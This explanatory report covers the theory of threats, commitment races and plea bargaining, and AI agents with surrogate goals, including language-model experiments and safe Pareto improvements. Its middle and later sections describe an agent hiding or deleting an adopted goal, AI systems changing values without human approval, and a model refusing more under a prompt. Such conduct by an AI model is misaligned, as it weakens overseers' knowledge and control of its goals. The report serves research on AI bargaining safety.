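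These rules would prevent some disasters but not threats. If Alice is the first to register, and commits to pressing her button unless Bob pays, his safest response is to cancel his own commitment to refuse and pay her. To avoid this, he would have to register before she did, so agents would still race to register first. Agents might also commit by means that the record doesn't cover. A fanatic has no reason to use the record, but the delay could still save Bob from her if he hears about her before his refusal becomes binding.

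Longer delays could also prevent useful deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. For example, two firms racing to invent the same drug might agree to share the profits, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards. Waiting a minute would not prevent such a deal, but waiting until everyone understood the situation would.

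### Committing carefully before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that very advanced AI systems would not need to hurry. Each could think for almost as long as it liked about what to demand, provided it committed before looking at the other's commitment. Each would also know that the other was doing the same, so it would try to choose a demand compatible with the other's.

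They might still both ask for slightly too much, so the essay proposes punishments that grow with the size of the overlap. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each. If both had demanded 60% under the same rule, they would have ended up with 20% each.

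The second part of the punishment is needed to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could safely demand 70%. It would get 70% if the other agent asked for only 30%, and it would still keep 49% if the other stood firm.

This method works only if the harm can be done in small amounts. Alice's button destroys either all of Bob's money or none of it, so if her commitment clashes with his, he loses all of it.

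Within days, the essay's author began to doubt the argument. The author worried that an agent might be unable to think about what to demand without accurately imagining the other agent, which would expose it to the other's threats before it had committed. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but then found a flaw that might make it fail. An agent could add an exception to its policy, under which it gives in to any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. Adding the exception seems harmless, because nobody can decide to become a rock because of an exception they don't know about. But if careful agents all add it, a threatener who turns herself into a rock without thinking about them will get what she wants.

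Bob would be making the same exception if he paid only the six fanatics. That would be harmless, because they would have threatened him whatever he did. The hard case is a threatener who knew nothing about Bob but committed to her threat because she guessed that most targets would pay. The policies of targets in general influenced her even though Bob's own did not, and her guess will be right if every target makes an exception for her.

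Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. Getting better at the board game Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself, because the copy improves too. More capable agents will be better at finding fair agreements, but also at finding ways to get slightly more than their share. A commenter under Chan's *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), a research note on how AI models behave when they can't communicate, is similarly concerned that a language model that cooperates because it expects other models to reason as it does may be exploited by models that don't. The commenter thinks there is some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable to this. Bob would make a similar mistake if he refused every threat because he assumed that all threateners had thought about the problem as carefully as he had.

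## One threatener facing many different targets

When Alice presses her button on Bob, she loses $500 and gains nothing. But if she has other targets who are watching, Bob's ruin may persuade them to pay.

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, raised this problem in *Blackmail, continued* (2014), using the example of American plea bargaining. A prosecutor piles up charges so that a defendant convicted at trial will face an enormous sentence, then offers to accept a guilty plea to something lesser. According to *Guilt and Guilty Pleas*, such pleas may account for 90% to 95% of American convictions. Armstrong argues that the threat works only if prosecutors occasionally find someone who turns the offer down and make sure that person gets a ridiculous sentence. A defendant who announces that he will never plead guilty therefore gives prosecutors someone to punish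 as an example.

If all defendants followed UDT, they would all refuse and the threats would stop. Even a few refusers among many yielders would be safe if everyone were perfectly rational and could read each other's minds, since punishing the refusers would then have no effect on the yielders. Real defendants and prosecutors aren't like this, so Armstrong concludes that even a perfect follower of UDT must sometimes give in.

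A threatener has less reason to punish a refusal when no other targets are watching. A doctor in Finland, commenting under the post, describes relatives who threaten complaints or bad press unless a fairly healthy grandfather goes straight to a nursing home. The doctor has never given in, and has suffered only some badmouthing. Each family wants a place for just one patient, so it gains little by punishing a doctor as a warning to others.

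### What the yielders have to know

One commenter suggested that refusers would be safe, however few they were, if they could credibly distinguish themselves from everyone else. Someone pointed out in reply that the yielders must also know that the threatener can tell refusers from yielders. Otherwise, yielders who see a refuser go unpunished may expect the same treatment if they refuse. A refuser's safety therefore depends on what he can show, what the threatener can recognise, and what the yielders believe about both.

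The thread mentions a group of 10 UDT agents and 1,000 CDT agents. Suppose the UDT agents are refusers, the CDT agents are yielders, and Alice demands $1,000 from each. As before, pressing the button costs her $500 per person. If she spares the refusers, some yielders may decide that refusing works and start refusing too. We can assume at first that she also spares them.

| What Alice does about the 10 refusers | Yielders who stop paying | Alice's total gain |
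|---|---|---|
| Presses the button on all of them | 0 | $995,000 |
| Spares them | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Spares them | 5 | $995,000 |
| Spares them | 20 | $980,000 |

Sparing the refusers saves the threatener $5,000, but she loses more than that if more than five of the 1,000 yielders draw the wrong conclusion. She might therefore punish the refusers even if she knows exactly who they are.

The sum leaves several things out. If Alice presses the button on the yielders who stop paying, each costs her $1,500 instead of $1,000, and four of them are enough to cancel the saving. But their losses would also warn the other yielders, who might then keep paying. The sum also omits the cost of identifying refusers and any reputation that carries over to later threats. It assumes that the yielders need examples, but they might believe Alice's threat for some other reason.

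Alice may not need to punish all ten refusers. A yielder does better to pay if refusing would give him more than a one in ten chance of losing his $10,000. If he judges this chance by what happens to people who refuse, Alice can press the button on two of the ten, picked at random, and he will still pay. This costs her only $1,000. Each refuser then loses $2,000 on average, twice what a yielder pays. Any rate of punishment that keeps the yielders paying must be above D/H, and at any such rate refusers lose more on average than yielders. If Bob has the same payoffs as everyone else and his own refusal won't change Alice's behaviour, he should pay, as Armstrong says.

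### Is a plea offer a threat?

This report has counted a demand as a threat if doing the harm would leave the speaker worse off than if she had never made the demand. By that test, a plea offer is a trade when the prosecutor would have tried the defendant on the same charges anyway, because she is offering a shorter sentence in return for being spared the work of a trial. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* argues similarly that when a defendant turns down five years and receives twenty after a trial, the long sentence comes from the criminal law, and that such sentences might become more common if plea bargaining ended.

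But many defendants would never have faced a trial. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, argue that prosecutors have far more cases than they can try, and charge many people only because they expect them to plead guilty. Without plea bargaining, they would have to drop most of these cases unless their budgets grew. Trying one of these defendants would take time that the prosecutor would rather spend on something else, so her offer is a threat.

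Paul Hayes, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), had forged a cheque for $88.30, a crime that carried two to ten years in prison. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty, and threatened otherwise to seek a new indictment under a law that imposed a life sentence for a third felony. Hayes refused and received life. The Court's majority agreed that the prosecutor had carried out a threat, but held that this was not punishment as long as Hayes had been free to accept or reject the offer.

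That ruling was about what the Constitution allows, but Justice Powell's dissent comes closer to the cost test. The prosecutor had the evidence for the heavier charge from the start but initially chose not to bring it, so Powell inferred that he thought a life sentence unreasonable and against the public interest. If so, the prosecutor responded to Hayes's refusal by doing something he considered worse than his original plan, which makes it a threat in the sense used here.

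The pressure on the defendant doesn't by itself show that the prosecutor is making a threat, because a warning can create the same pressure. *The Problem of Voluntariness and Coercion in the Negotiated Plea* quotes the philosopher Kipnis, who compares the prosecutor to a gunman because a reasonable person would give in to either. A reasonable person would also step back from a collapsing bridge after hearing a warning, though the person giving the warning isn't threatening anyone.

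Armstrong's example therefore fits many plea offers but not all of them, and even when it fits, c can vary a great deal. A trial is expensive, but a commenter under Armstrong's post doubts that, once a trial is going to happen anyway, pursuing many charges costs a prosecutor much more than pursuing a few. The prosecutor could then make an example of the defendant at little extra cost.

### Signs that yielders can't acquire

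Bob might show Alice privately that he is a refuser, so that she can leave him alone without anyone noticing. This is the opposite of the usual advice to be as public as possible about refusing. It fails if the yielders find out, because they will all ask to talk to her privately too.

Threateners do seem to quietly spare some targets in this way. *No Justice, No Pleas* (Crespo, 2022) quotes the Massachusetts judge Henry Lummus, who wrote in 1937 that prosecutors dislike spending time on small cases, and that someone appealing a petty case who stubbornly refused to plead guilty had a good chance of a small penalty or none. In such cases, a trial takes a lot of the prosecutor's time and effort relative to the value of a conviction, and few other defendants are likely to be paying attention.

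Alternatively, Alice can spare Bob openly if he has a mark that yielders know they lack. When the police let a diplomat go because of diplomatic immunity, other drivers don't conclude that they can ignore the police too. If the ten refusers had such a mark, Alice could spare them in front of everybody and keep the full $1,000,000.

A mark may fail to protect its holders even if yielders can't fake it. Suppose the mark is a verified program that never pays threateners, and anyone can install it. Alice then loses $1,000 for every yielder who installs it. If she expects many yielders to install it, she has a reason to punish the first people who do. The mark protects a small group best when nobody else can acquire it, even by changing their policy.

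Innocence doesn't work as such a mark, even though a guilty defendant can't become innocent, because the prosecutor can't see it. *Prosecutorial resources, plea bargaining, and the decision to go to trial*, by Baker and Mezzetti, models a defendant who knows whether he is guilty and a prosecutor who doesn't. In the model, all the innocent defendants reject the plea offer, but so do some of the guilty ones. If the prosecutor let everyone who refused go free, the rest of the guilty would have good reason to refuse too.

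The charge itself is easier to see. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar repeat a New York public defender's story about prosecutors who decided that forgery was worse than robbery. Forgery defendants would not plead guilty to felony charges, and the prosecutors soon gave way. A robber can't turn himself into a forgery defendant, so the prosecutors could give way to the forgers without promising anything to the robbers. (The robbers might still have learned that refusing works if enough people do it.)

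### More refusers, or a common fund

If nobody can tell refusers from yielders, enough refusers can still protect everyone. With 1,010 targets, threatening all of them and punishing every refusal stops being profitable for Alice once 674 are refusers, the same two-thirds threshold as before. If she can keep the yielders paying by punishing only one refusal in five, each refuser costs her $100 on average, and it would take 919 refusers to make the threats unprofitable.

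Commenters under Armstrong's post also proposed a mutual fund against blackmail, or a scheme in which the whole group rewards the members who would lose least by refusing. A fund that only the ten refusers paid into wouldn't help them, because if Alice pressed the button on all ten, they would lose $100,000 in total however they shared the loss.

A fund becomes much more useful if Alice can't punish everybody. Suppose her button works only once. If all 1,010 people refuse, one of them loses $10,000, and the group can repay him with about $10 each, far less than the $1,000 each would otherwise pay Alice. If the punishment is prison instead, a fund can support the prisoner's family while he is away, though it can't give him back those years.

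### Refusing together

Prosecutors are in roughly this position. Crespo heard the head prosecutor of a large American city say that the office files about 7,000 felony cases a year but can hold only 400 to 500 trials. If 5,000 defendants refused to plead guilty and the prosecutor picked 500 of them at random for trial, each would have a one in ten chance of being tried. With Bob's payoffs, that is the probability at which refusing becomes as good as paying.

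Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar explain why this rarely happens. They compare defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing a man with a single bullet. The soldiers could overwhelm him if they all attacked, but he threatens to shoot whoever attacks first. A prosecutor can do the same by ranking defendants in order of priority for trial. The defendant at the top of the list knows that he will be tried if he doesn't plead guilty, so he pleads guilty. The prosecutor still has the resources for a trial, so the second defendant faces the same threat and pleads guilty too, and so on down the list. For this to work, defendants have to know roughly where they are on the list, but they can usually infer that from the seriousness of the charge.

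A pledge to refuse unravels in the same way. The person at the top of the list won't sign, because he would be the one to stand trial. That puts the second person at the top, so he won't sign either.

This argument assumes that everyone pleads guilty when his turn comes. A true refuser near the top would use up the prosecutor's one trial and protect everybody behind him, so the prosecutor has a reason to move recognisable refusers to the bottom, where they may escape trial. But the yielders have to know about the new order. Otherwise, if they see the defendant they thought was first refuse and go free, the next one may doubt that the prosecutor will try him.

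Crespo thinks Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar are too pessimistic about collective refusal, partly because they leave out community organisers. Arrests are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, so organisers could build trust there before anyone faces charges. They could also support the families of people who go to prison. Defendants who abandoned the refusal and pleaded guilty would find it hard to hide, since guilty pleas take place in open court. Only some defendants would need to refuse. Where courts are already at capacity with trials in 1% to 5% of cases, persuading another 5% of defendants to insist on a trial would at least double the number of trials.

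Crespo's main evidence is the prosecution of people arrested during protests in Washington at President Trump's inauguration in January 2017. There were 230 defendants, and the city's courts had held only 226 jury trials the previous year. More than half of the defendants signed an agreement to stand together in demanding trials. Twenty pleaded guilty. The prosecution won no convictions against the others, and most of them never went to trial.

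The prosecutors may have had reasons besides the numbers to drop the cases. They had withheld evidence that could have helped the defendants, which weakened the prosecution. As Crespo acknowledges, the protesters also shared a cause, which most defendants do not. And they were easy to tell apart from other defendants, so dropping their cases gave the others little reason to expect the same.

In San Diego, defendants resisted without having to sacrifice themselves for each other. *Resisting Mass Immigrant Prosecutions* (2024) describes the mass prosecutions that the federal government began there in July 2018 for the misdemeanour of crossing the border unlawfully. The government planned to prosecute up to 100 people a day, and similar programmes elsewhere had relied for years on immediate guilty pleas. In San Diego, defence lawyers objected to the proceedings from the start, and a charity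 and private donors paid for defendants' release on bond.

At first the government deported people as soon as they were released, and more than 1,000 cases ended in dismissal. After it stopped doing so in October, hundreds of defendants could stay with their families while their cases went on. At least 86 cases went to trial, and defendants won at least 20 of them.

In the threat game, the bond money reduced H, because much of the pressure to plead guilty at once came from the prospect of waiting in jail. Defendants who were free and hoped to stay in the country also had good reasons of their own to fight. When defendants refused to plead guilty, prosecutors spent up to 60 hours of lawyers' time on a single misdemeanour. The prosecutors never came close to 100 defendants a day, but the programme continued on a smaller scale until the pandemic ended it in 2020.

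Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar expect a state to adapt if defendants succeed too often, for example by giving prosecutors more money or making trials cheaper. Crespo replies that the sums would be enormous and that voters might not want to pay them. Alice's targets also can't be sure whether she will adapt. If they refuse together because her button works only once, they are safe only until she can afford one that works repeatedly.

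## Paying sometimes, and surrogate goals

A refuser loses everything whenever his signal fails, whether because the threatener misreads him, commits before she sees the signal, or wants to make an example of him. Two other policies make such failures less harmful. Bob can pay at random, just rarely enough that threatening him is unprofitable. Or he can let an AI agent manage his money and make the agent care about something that Alice can threaten without hurting him.

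### Paying just rarely enough

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* takes the first idea from a solution to the ultimatum game that Yudkowsky put into a work of fiction. Suppose someone proposes to keep $6 of $10 and give you $4, and you think $5 each is fair. If you always accept, people will keep making you such offers, but if you always reject, you both get nothing whenever you honestly disagree about what is fair. So you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they can't gain by offering you less than you think is fair, and you still usually get $4.

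Samin applies the same rule to the game of chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve they get 0 each, and if both go straight they get −100 each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as the fair payoff. Suppose the other driver has committed to going straight. If you swerve with a probability of 97%, she gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, which is less than she would have got from the coin toss, even though you almost always give in. You lose about 4 on average, whereas you would lose 100 if you never gave in.

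If Bob pays with probability *s*, Alice gains $1,000 × *s* − $500 × (1 − *s*) on average by threatening him. This is negative when *s* is below 1/3, or c/(D + c) in general, which matches her two-thirds threshold because Bob then refuses more than two-thirds of the time. If Bob pays just under a third of the time, a mistaken threat costs him about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he never pays.

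He saves much less than the driver does because Alice loses little by pressing her button. If he could retaliate, so that c was $2,500 and H was $11,000, he could pay 71% of the time, and a mistaken threat would cost him about $3,900. But if the threatener is a ransomware gang that can publish files at almost no cost, he can hardly ever pay.

Bob's signal also doesn't have to be quite as reliable. When each threat costs him $7,000, he does better than a yielder if he faces less than a seventh as many threats, rather than less than a tenth.

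The rule could also help the two AI systems that went to war because one wanted $62.50 out of $100 and the other thought $50 was fair. If the second system accepts the first's demand with a probability just under 80%, they will usually reach a deal. However, a commenter under Samin's post warns that views of fairness may differ much more in complicated real-world disputes. The rule could then be almost as wasteful as never giving in.

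### Showing a probability

If Bob always refuses, Alice can have some doubt about him and still leave him alone, because she only makes a threat when she is less than about two-thirds sure that he will refuse. If he pays just under a third of the time, even a small doubt is enough for her to threaten him. For example, if she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is really a yielder, she puts the probability of a refusal at only 60%. If he paid 20% of the time instead, she would leave him alone unless her doubt exceeded about 17%, but a mistaken threat would cost him $8,200 on average.

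With most signs of character, refusers can pay only occasionally before threatening the group becomes profitable. For example, 83% of targets who show the 95/5 sign are refusers. If these refusers paid about 19% of the time, threatening the group would be only just unprofitable, and the refusers' average loss would fall from $500 to about $415.

A track record can reveal a probability, but only slowly. Threatening a target who pays 30% of the time is unprofitable, while threatening one who pays 40% of the time is profitable. Alice would have to see roughly a hundred responses before the record was typically eight times as likely under the right probability as under the wrong one. A target who always refuses needs only five refusals to distinguish himself just as well from one who pays 40% of the time. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies this problem in other games and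 shows that the best probability to commit to when the other side sees it perfectly can be a poor choice when she has only a limited number of observations.

Bob can't avoid the problem by rolling a die in advance. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) distinguishes committing to a probability from choosing a commitment at random, where the other player sees the result before acting. If Alice could see Bob's roll, she would threaten him exactly when the result committed him to paying. So he has to roll after she makes the threat, and he must be unable to ignore the result, since paying will always be $9,000 cheaper than refusing.

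Bob could tie his answer to the next draw of a public lottery. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, suggest using such public randomness, or cryptographic coin flips, so that others can verify that someone who promised to randomise did so. If Alice can read Bob's program, she can also check the probability directly.

Bob has to draw once and stick to the result. If he drew again each time Alice repeated her demand, she could ask three times before pressing the button and get her money 70% of the time. Commenters under Samin's post notice a similar weakness in bargaining, where a proposer can start with a terrible offer and improve it slightly after each rejection. Samin suggests rejecting the early offers and randomising only over the last one. But a commenter points out that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as new information, and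 that these are hard to tell from tactics.

A government that drew lots to decide whether to pay a hostage's ransom would also face accusations of gambling with lives. When a commenter raised this, Samin suggested publishing statistics on past decisions instead of rolling dice in public. Few governments have dealt with enough kidnappings for such statistics to be precise.

Bob also has to know Alice's payoffs. Suppose he thinks pressing the button costs her $500 when it really costs $100. If he pays a third of the time, she gains about $267 per threat on average, and he should have paid less than 9% of the time. Alice therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much carrying out the threat would cost her. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse outright.

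### Something harmless to threaten

The second policy, adopting a surrogate goal, lets the threatener keep her income but changes what happens when a threat fails. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threateners will target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

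In Baumann's example, an agent cares about money but even more about survival, so people can extort money from it with death threats. It changes its goals so that it also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. A threatener can now threaten to make such a sphere unless the agent pays. The agent may still pay, but if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, she only makes a sphere and doesn't kill the agent.

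People can't easily make themselves care about spheres, but they might be able to build AI agents that do. Suppose Bob's agent manages his $10,000, and if Alice threatens to burn $500 of her own money, it responds exactly as it would if she threatened to press the button.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to press the button and the agent pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
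| Alice threatens to press the button, the agent refuses, she presses it | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens to burn $500 and the agent pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens to burn $500, the agent refuses, she burns it | $9,500 | $10,000 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, because the agent is just as likely to pay and carrying out either one is equally bad for her. Baumann calls such a goal threatener-neutral. Someone who refuses to pay deprives threateners of income, which gives them a reason to punish him or to commit before he does. They have no such reason to oppose a neutral surrogate goal. Because Alice has no preference between the two threats, Bob might make burning money slightly less bad for her so that she chooses that threat.

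The surrogate goal should also allow for bigger threats. If the agent cared only about a single sphere, a threatener who wanted to make a bigger threat might add a death threat. Baumann suggests making the agent care about the sphere's size, so that the threatener would threaten to build a bigger one instead. It might even be possible to choose a goal whose violation Bob would welcome, such as preventing Alice from giving $500 to a hospital, though Baumann thinks this version would be especially fragile.

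### What Alice has to believe

A refuser has to convince Alice that he won't pay, whereas Bob, if he uses a surrogate goal, has to convince her that his agent is as willing to pay as before. She has good reason to doubt this, because if she only ever threatened to burn her own money, Bob would be better off with an agent that ignored those threats. If she suspects that he has built such an agent, she will threaten to press the button instead.

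However, her disbelief leaves Bob no worse off than he would be without the surrogate goal, because the agent still responds to the button as it always did. This is the policy's main advantage over refusing, where disbelief can cost him $9,000 more than paying would have.

Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, explains why an agent would find it hard to show threateners that it has a surrogate goal. We learn what an agent cares about mainly by watching what it does. An agent that often works to stay alive clearly cares about survival, but a well-designed agent with the surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres won't waste resources on that goal when nobody is threatening to make any. Its behaviour therefore gives threateners no evidence that it cares about the spheres. The agent could spend some resources on the surrogate goal anyway, or its designers could make its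 goals readable from the start.

An agent that has a surrogate goal also has a motive to hide it, since nobody can exploit a goal they don't know about. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. The agent might also want to delete the goal later, or protect it with another surrogate goal. Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, thought this instability made the idea fail. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. An agent that follows UDT may not need to change its goals, because taking threats about spheres seriously can be part of its best policy.

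Even a threatener who believes in the surrogate goal may not target it. For example, burning money might embarrass Alice in front of her business partners without Bob knowing this. He can allow for that possibility by letting her burn only $400, but this makes her threats cheaper and raises the probability of refusal needed to deter her from 67% to 71%. Baumann sees an unavoidable trade-off between deflecting more threats and keeping a strong bargaining position.

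### Language models with a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether a language model can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version, to burn the same amount. They sampled 20 of the model's answers to each threat to estimate how often it gave in.

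Oesterheld and colleagues tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or training the model further, on examples in which it answered surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The third had three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether a text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten text. The fourth was the same as the third, except that they fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

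Keeping the conversations separate matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. In the last step, the model sees only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, it will respond to harmless and ordinary threats in the same way.

To check for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A surrogate goal shouldn't change the model's behaviour in these scenarios.

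| Method | Match between answers to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't have this effect on GPT-4.

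The results are limited to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long overtaken, and Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones almost as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before testing.

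The experiments measured how an agent responds to threats, but they did not include a threatener who had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. Even a small difference between how the agent responds to the original threat and to the surrogate threat could matter to a threatener. Suppose Bob's agent gives in to 50% of threats to press the button but only 47% of threats to burn money. Alice would prefer to threaten the button unless Bob let her burn about $415 instead of $500. The three-step method might be easier for her to verify than a fine-tuned model, since she could read the short program that runs the steps, but she would still have to test how well the model detects and rewrites threats.

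### The temptation to stand firm

The most serious objection is that surrogate goals make conflict less harmful, which gives people a reason to be tougher. For example, a caravan meets bandits in a forest. If the bandits have real guns, the caravan earns $3 by giving in and loses $2 by resisting. The merchant who owns the caravan promises that his guards will react to toy guns exactly as they would to real ones, so the bandits switch to toys. The caravan now earns $4 by giving in and $9 by resisting. The merchant would therefore prefer guards who always resist. Such guards would keep his promise, because they would resist real guns too.

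Nobody has to plan this. If many merchants use the scheme, those whose guards happen to be stubborn will earn more, and others will copy them. Bandits who notice will go back to real guns and will then face guards who resist.

One reply is that the merchant promised too little. He should promise that his guards will react to toy guns as they would have reacted to real guns if toy guns had never been an option. The bandits should go on using real guns until he does. Such a promise would remove the problem, but it is unclear how anyone could make or check it, because a world without the scheme might have differed in many other ways.

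The temptation to become tougher also depends on who makes the later decisions. If an AI agent gives itself a surrogate goal, it makes all its later decisions with that goal, so it has no wish to become tougher. Bob, however, doesn't mind if Alice burns her money, and he may retrain his agent every year, which gives him chances to make it tougher. He could reduce the temptation by delegating. For example, two people in a dispute could sign contracts that pay their lawyers as if the harmless threats were real. A lawyer would then have no reason to agree if her client asked her to stand firm, although the client might have hired a tougher lawyer to begin with.

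### Changes that leave nobody worse off

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Another is to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on when agents would want to adopt such changes.

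The agenda offers two versions of the condition that the merchant's stubborn guards violate. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same as it would have if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a disputed resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would stay out. This agent meets the first condition but not the second. The agenda leaves open whether the second is necessary.

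If an agent adopts a surrogate goal, it matters whether it does so before or after deciding how firmly to bargain. An agent that already has the goal stands to lose from threats against it, whereas one that decides how firmly to bargain first can be reckless because it doesn't yet care about the goal. Hasty commitments could also rule out surrogate goals. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal in a war that left no humans to ask.

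Agents also need a reason to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that read each other's code and can renegotiate. Each program contains an ordinary bargaining policy. The programs compute the outcome of these policies, and if it is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they adopt that improvement. For example, two AI assistants that insist on different meeting times could fall back on a third time instead of cancelling the meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player who is certain that others won't punish willingness to renegotiate never expects to lose by using such a program.

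According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, this result also requires each side to verify how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances. That is more than Alice needs to know about a refuser.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for promises that are easier to check, because they doubt that anyone can verify a surrogate goal when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads. They propose a token game. The players agree in advance what will really happen for each combination of moves, then write their moves on paper and reveal them together. Others can then see whether the players do what they promised. Each result must be at least as good for both players as the corresponding result of the original game, and the payoffs must keep the same proportions so that neither player has a reason to play differently.

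A token game can't simply make refusing harmless to Bob, because he decides for himself in it and would then always refuse. Payments between him and Alice don't help either. Their total wealth is already as large as possible both when she makes no threat and when he pays. Any improvement would therefore have to leave Bob's $10,000 and $9,000 in those cases unchanged, and keeping the proportions then leaves his $0 after a refused threat unchanged too.

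Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by bringing in an outsider. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that if Bob refuses Alice's threat, she won't press the real button. She will still end up with $9,500 and Bob with nothing, but the $10,500 that the button would have wasted will go to whoever has bought the right to it. A buyer who thinks there is a 5% chance of a refused threat would pay up to $525, which Alice and Bob can share whether or not a threat is refused. They must not learn the price until they have played, because it would tell them how likely the buyer thinks a refusal is.

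Both of them would have to sign before Alice decides whether to threaten Bob, and few courts would enforce a contract about extortion. Bob would also still lose his $10,000 after a refusal. A surrogate goal can save that money, but only if Alice believes that his agent would be as willing to pay as if the money were really at stake.
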